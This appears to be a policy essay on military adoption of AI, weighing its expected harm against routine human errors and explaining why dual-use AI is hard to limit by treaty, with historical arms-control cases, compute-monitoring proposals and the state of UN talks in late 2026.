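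People can also follow a procedure even when they know the alarm is false. According to one official account, staff at all the command posts were convinced during the 3 June alarm that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still escalated the alert, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

AI could catch some of the errors that tired staff miss, as in Central Command's new intelligence checks. In 1980, even simple software could have reported within seconds that NORAD's missile count did not match the satellite and radar data.

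Finally, adopting AI slowly may also lead to deaths, if it causes a force to lose a war or take longer to win it. If Iraq had fired more missiles after the restrictions on Patriot batteries in 2003, the restrictions could have caused more deaths than the original fault. Defense Secretary Hegseth argues for speed because of a similar concern.

This is a good case for using AI where it clearly reduces errors or gives a large military advantage, but a weaker one for putting one model into every function at once. For example, a force could quickly adopt software that checks old target records while releasing new targeting models in stages. The Iran campaign doesn't show that fast adoption wins wars, because American forces were much stronger than Iran's anyway.

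### Expected harm with and without AI

A fair comparison has to include both frequent small errors and rare large failures. For each option, the expected harm in a year is:

expected harm = (number of routine errors × average harm) + (chance of a very large failure × its harm)

Suppose that a force without AI makes 200 serious routine errors a year. AI halves that to 100, but adds a yearly chance p of a very large failure that does as much harm as 5,000 routine errors. Counting harm in routine errors:

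Without AI: 200

With AI: 100 + 5,000p

The two are equal when p is 100/5,000, or 2 percent a year. Below that, AI reduces expected harm, and above it, AI increases it. The break-even chance depends heavily on the size of the large failure:

| Harm of the large failure, in routine errors | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

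Using AI to halve errors in supply planning could therefore justify a fairly high risk of a large failure, but halving errors near nuclear command would justify almost no such risk.

Here p is how much AI adds to the chance of a catastrophe. A force without AI also runs some risk of one, as the 1979 alarm shows. If AI made such alarms less likely, p could be negative, and AI would be better on both counts.

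Containment can change which option is better. If p is 3 percent, AI's expected harm is 250, compared with 200 without AI. Suppose safeguards reduce p to 1 percent but slow the work enough to raise routine errors from 100 to 120. AI's expected harm then falls to 170, which makes it the better choice.

The calculation can also include the risk of losing a war for lack of AI. If going without AI adds a 1 percent yearly chance of a defeat as harmful as 20,000 routine errors, the expected harm without AI rises from 200 to 400, and the break-even chance of a large failure rises from 2 to 6 percent. But if the rival also adopts AI, both sides take on the risk of a large failure, possibly without either gaining an advantage.

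AI may also change how many decisions a force makes. If AI halves the error rate but the force makes four times as many decisions, routine errors double from 200 to 400, and AI does more harm even if p is zero. The comparison should therefore be between achieving the same military result with AI and without it.

A force could learn little about p, the yearly chance of a large failure, from several years without one. If p were 2 percent, the force would still have an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a large failure. It would need about 148 such years to be 95 percent confident that p was below 2 percent.

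### Data that could settle the comparison

Routine errors are the easier half to measure. A force could give two similar staffs the same exercise, one with AI and one without, and plant bad records in both. It would need to publish the number of decisions, the number of errors, and how long staff took to notice each error. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time.

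Near misses, unlike large failures, are common enough to analyze statistically. If a force recorded how many functions each fault reached before someone stopped it, analysts could see whether faults that reached three functions were becoming more common.

No armed force appears to publish figures of this kind. The American figures cover users and targets, not errors. Civilian data is poor too. Reid and colleagues write that incident databases mostly contain failures that are already public, and so miss the smaller ones that organisations find internally.

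Secrecy is partly justified, because an enemy could use detailed error rates to choose where to attack. But some of the gap may exist because nobody records the failures. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers, although it estimated there were two or three a year. After the alarms, two senators published figures on how often the warning system had raised alerts, and Congress's audit office published a study of what went wrong.

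## Why widespread use makes AI hard to limit by treaty

An armed force can contain faults in its own models, even when it can't easily withdraw them, but it can't control the models its rivals use. Governments have often dealt with rivals' weapons through arms control agreements, which limit what each side may build, keep or use. They have limited long-range missiles, poison gas and battleships this way, but they have never seriously considered limiting electricity or the internal combustion engine. A general-purpose AI model can help plan a missile strike, but it also resembles electricity, because almost every part of an armed force can use it.

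### Distinguishability and integration

Two scholars of international relations, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, set out to explain why some technologies are harder to limit than others. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments will not limit a weapon unless they can find out whether the other side is cheating.
2. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, governments need closer monitoring to find out.
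3. If armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, close monitoring also reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.
4. If both conditions hold, monitoring that is close enough to catch cheating reveals more than governments will accept, so agreement usually fails.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how the technology looks, how engineers develop it, where forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

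Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and additional copies are cheap. Inspectors who examine such a technology may also learn about other equipment that shares its parts or is in the same building.

An invented example shows how the two properties combine. Suppose a treaty bans one kind of military work, and a country secretly does it at two of its 200 industrial sites. If the work looks different from outside, satellites can find both sites and inspectors need to visit only those. If all 200 sites look alike, inspectors who choose at random have to visit 137 of them for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. The number of visits that expose unrelated military secrets then depends on how many sites hold any:

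| | 5% of sites hold other secrets | 60% of sites hold other secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Banned work is easy to distinguish (2 visits) | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Banned work is hard to distinguish (137 visits) | 6.9 | 82 |

A government might accept seven such visits but would almost certainly refuse 82.

Vaynman and Volpe tested their argument on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Five of these changed so much over time that they count twice, which makes 29 episodes:

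| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
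| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, later satellites | One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

Only five episodes involve technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, the combination that matters most for AI. Vaynman and Volpe also relied on their own ratings of the technologies, and they claim only that these properties affect the chance of agreement when other things are equal. Their case is therefore more convincing where a single technology changed and the prospects for a treaty changed with it.

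### Long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same launch facilities and boosters for its space rockets and its missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground, while the missiles now stood in hardened underground silos. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. It then agreed on limits with the Soviet Union in the SALT I and SALT II negotiations.

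The Soviet nuclear force had also caught up with the American one, and spy satellites had improved. But Vaynman and Volpe point out that in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts attributed their greater confidence to the differences between the rockets, not to better satellites. The Cuban Missile Crisis had given both governments a strong reason to cooperate, but it happened in 1962, so it can't explain why talks failed in 1964 and succeeded later.

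Satellites, by contrast, became harder to limit. When governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, they did not require inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise an orbiting weapon. During the 1970s, engineers built spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Armed forces also came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses came to depend on them for shipping and surveying.

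Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators often asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

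Hostility between the two governments is not a sufficient explanation, because in a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles they accepted very intrusive inspections of their missile bases. They did not trust each other enough to open their satellites to inspection as well.

However, a government that doesn't want a treaty can use verification as an excuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but no scientist had calculated either number. Opponents of a ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The problem was real, but science could not determine how much risk of cheating a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. American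 officials who wanted to keep anti-satellite weapons would likewise have had good reason to emphasise the difficulty of inspection, so their stated reasons are imperfect evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's theory.

### How nuclear technology could be inspected

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. Yet most countries have accepted international inspectors under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear plants are isolated from other military technology, so an inspector in a power station learns almost nothing about tanks, aircraft or communications. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industry secrets, but they raised no concern about their armed forces. They also saw a benefit in inspections,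 which would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that there is a clear line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. This conflicts with the view that the two uses are hard to distinguish, unless the two views concern different stages of an inspection. From outside, an enrichment plant looks much the same whatever it produces, but an inspector inside can measure how far the uranium has been enriched.

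Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although the 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can similarly show whether the owner of a language model uses it to choose targets. Researchers are studying how such models produce their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

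*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) identifies two further differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and governments can restrict who gets them, but no ingredient of AI is as easy to control. A treaty can also draw a clear line between having a nuclear weapon and not having one, because even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position. AI becomes more useful by degrees, so there is no obvious place to draw the line.

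The history of chemical weapons suggests that wide civilian use of a technology does not by itself prevent a treaty. Chemical companies supply much of the world economy, yet governments agreed on inspections in 1993. Companies insisted on limits to protect their trade secrets. But few military units ever handled chemical weapons, so for AI, spread through armed forces may be a bigger obstacle than spread through business. If so, each new military use of AI makes compliance with a future treaty harder to verify.

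### From weapons to general-purpose AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to limit military AI will fail. They expect military and civilian systems to look the same, with any difference hidden in the software. They also expect governments to refuse inspectors access to that software because so many of their forces and companies use it.

Armed forces can use the same general-purpose model to run an assistant that ranks targets and one that orders spare parts. The two differ in their instructions, their data and the actions they are allowed to take, so an inspector would need to see all of these to tell the assistants apart. Maven combines so many data sources that a thorough inspection would reveal much of what US Central Command knew about its enemies and a good deal about the gaps in that knowledge.

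But the prediction goes beyond the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and weapon platforms and deliberately excluded technologies that only support them, such as electricity, semiconductors, satellite navigation and railways. They call AI an enabling technology, so most of its military uses fall into the excluded group.

In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate 12 examples of the excluded technologies and classify ten as both hard to distinguish and widely used. No government has seriously tried to limit any of them. Including them would have given the theory many more apparent successes, but Vaynman and Volpe chose not to because governments had little to gain from limiting railways or semiconductors.

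The same could be true of AI in support functions. If governments never agree to limit software that summarises intelligence, the reason may be that each government wants the software, and fear of inspectors may have little to do with it. The theory matters only once governments want a limit and have to decide how to check it. A serious accident could make them want one, but checking it would still be a problem.

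The theory has stronger support for AI that controls a weapon, such as an armed drone that chooses its own targets, because the 24 technologies include drones and cyber weapons.

The disarmament of Germany after the First World War shows that access alone does not let inspectors tell military from civilian uses. The victors didn't need Germany's consent for intrusive inspections, so Germany could not block inspections to protect its secrets. Inspectors were told to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both kinds, and inspectors often could not tell which they were looking at. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the cover of railway work.

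### Monitoring computing power

The most promising objection to this pessimism is that AI depends on physical infrastructure. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use enough electricity to be detected from outside. AI Frontiers notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one supplier, ASML. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it.

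A few smuggled chips would also not defeat the controls, because a developer needs a great many chips in one project to train a leading model, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

Daley describes a possible agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a jointly run office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two didn't match. Developers could still train whatever they liked. Each side would only get warning of what the other was doing, which is easier to accept than a ban.

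Even checking that a run stayed below the threshold could reveal secrets. Monitors might look at how a data centre connects its chips, how busy the chips are and what data passes between them. They could then learn which facilities do military work and how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other side could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

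Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying will share less data, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes designing the monitoring to reveal only whether a country is complying, and letting the monitored country check what the monitors collected. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a determined state.

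A limit on computing power also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score on a well-known image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a developer could get the same result with one-sixteenth of the computing three years after a treaty set its limit. Daley adds that some newer models gain abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question, which requires no new training run.

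Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also make AI hard to limit by treaty. Open equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months, respectively, after OpenAI announced the originals. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The two measures differ, but an armed force can now get a nearly up-to-date model without training one.

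This most weakens controls meant to keep chips from particular countries. In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre thought that American export controls, if successful, would shut China out of the most advanced AI, but Kimi's results suggest that they have not done so. A limit that bound developers in both the United States and China would work better, because open-weight developers need large training runs too. But it could not remove models that people had already downloaded.

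Monitoring AI training would also miss many of the risks that arise later, when armed forces embed models in their systems. A limit on training might delay the next version of a model, but it would not stop an armed force from connecting the current version to its targeting, supply and cyber-defence systems.

### Narrow bans

Governments can ban particular uses of AI without banning AI itself. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation, which governments never tried. They did restrict particular products of industry, including exploding bullets, submarines and poison gas.

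Some narrow bans have worked well. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban prohibited that purpose without limiting the power of lasers, which have many other uses. Lamberth and Scharre think early bans like this one can be easier because armed forces do not yet rely on the weapon.

A weapon can escape a ban because of how the ban is worded. Before the First World War, governments had outlawed gas released from projectiles, so when Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, the attack was technically allowed. A ban on AI that "selects targets" could have a similar gap. If software ranks a hundred buildings by threat and leaves the choice to an officer, its maker could say that it only summarises intelligence and so falls outside the ban.

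Military value is a larger obstacle. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but governments have banned chemical weapons and not nuclear ones because they consider nuclear weapons too useful to give up. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best for weapons that aren't especially valuable. Armed forces currently value AI very highly.

Compliance is also hard to verify when a treaty limits software. A treaty could limit something visible instead. For example, a government worried about swarms of small intelligent drones could propose a ban on all small armed drones, because their size is easier to verify than their software. This approach doesn't work for an AI assistant used for intelligence work, which has no visible feature that a treaty could limit.

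Inspectors could look at the software itself, but its owner could change it as soon as they left. A device that reported every change would reveal this, but a routine update just before a crisis might look like cheating. If fifty systems each received a new model every month, the device would send 600 alerts a year.

### Rules of conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest getting around the problem of inspection by regulating what states do with a technology instead of whether they have it. Governments can often see the effects of an action without examining the software behind it.

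The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the usual model. It required American and Soviet ships to keep a safe distance and give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Because the agreement did not mention particular technologies, it did not become outdated when they changed. Klyman and Piliero also cite a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, though neither country could stop the other from having the means to do so. Lamberth and Scharre propose a similar agreement on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels.

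A government discovers a violation of a conduct rule only after the damage is done. Such rules also work only for conduct that others can see. Lamberth and Scharre say that a rival probably could not observe the use of AI in nuclear command, and the same is true of its use in most staff work.

Accidents are a less obvious threat to treaty limits, and an important one if AI makes some accidents more likely. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

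A false target record could have the same effect as the navigation error of 1940. If it led to an attack on a protected building, the country under attack would not know about the error and might assume that its enemy had abandoned the rule against such attacks. More reliable targeting would therefore help protect lives and preserve rules of conduct.

Existing law can hold a government responsible for the results of its software, but it doesn't limit how many functions use that software. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike, for example, could judge the attack on the school without first determining how much Maven had contributed.

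### International talks in December 2026

The most advanced negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on "an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

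Fewer governments want a binding treaty than supported the UN resolution. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The resolution's wording probably explains part of the difference, because it did not say that the instrument had to be binding.

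The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. At its November conference in Geneva, most governments at first supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker in the last hours. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

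A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and any of them can block that decision. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty there, but they would not have to join it.

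The outcome only weakly supports Vaynman and Volpe's theory. In Jurist's account, Russia argued that existing law was enough and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Neither objection was about inspectors learning secrets. The two governments may have had this worry too, but the talks failed before anyone had to agree on how to verify compliance with a treaty.

The main commitment on AI and nuclear weapons is still the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control the decision to use those weapons. It is a political promise with no way to verify compliance. Formal limits on nuclear weapons weakened when New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

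Summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 produced voluntary principles. Only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) says that UN discussions have since added a new forum on military uses of AI. A separate UN draft on AI governance passed a committee on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, but it concerns non-military uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

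Very little of this would affect a model that summarises intelligence, plans supplies or defends a network:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a model in a support function |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument on autonomous weapons | Experts to work on a text in 2027 and 2028 | None if it covers only weapons that attack without a person's approval |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Political promises | None on the summaries that leaders read |
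| Principles from military AI summits | Voluntary | Direct, but only where a government chooses to apply them |
| UN draft on AI governance | Approved by a committee | None, because it concerns non-military uses |
| Reporting of large training runs | Proposal | Indirect, through advance warning of new models |
| Rules of conduct | Some exist for ships and space | None on where the model is used, only on what forces do with its output |

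Voluntary principles come closest to limiting AI across military systems, because governments can apply them to any military use of it. Governments could use them to ask armed forces to test their models and record errors, but no outsider could check whether the forces had done so.

Rivals could also agree to tell each other about accidents. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the notices in the Incidents at Sea Agreement to dangerous AI incidents. A government whose software had caused an unintended attack or a false alarm would inform its rival quickly, without opening its systems to inspectors. The government would first have to know that its software was at fault, and the rival might not believe the notice. But such an agreement would cover a fault in any function, including functions that no weapons treaty is likely to cover.
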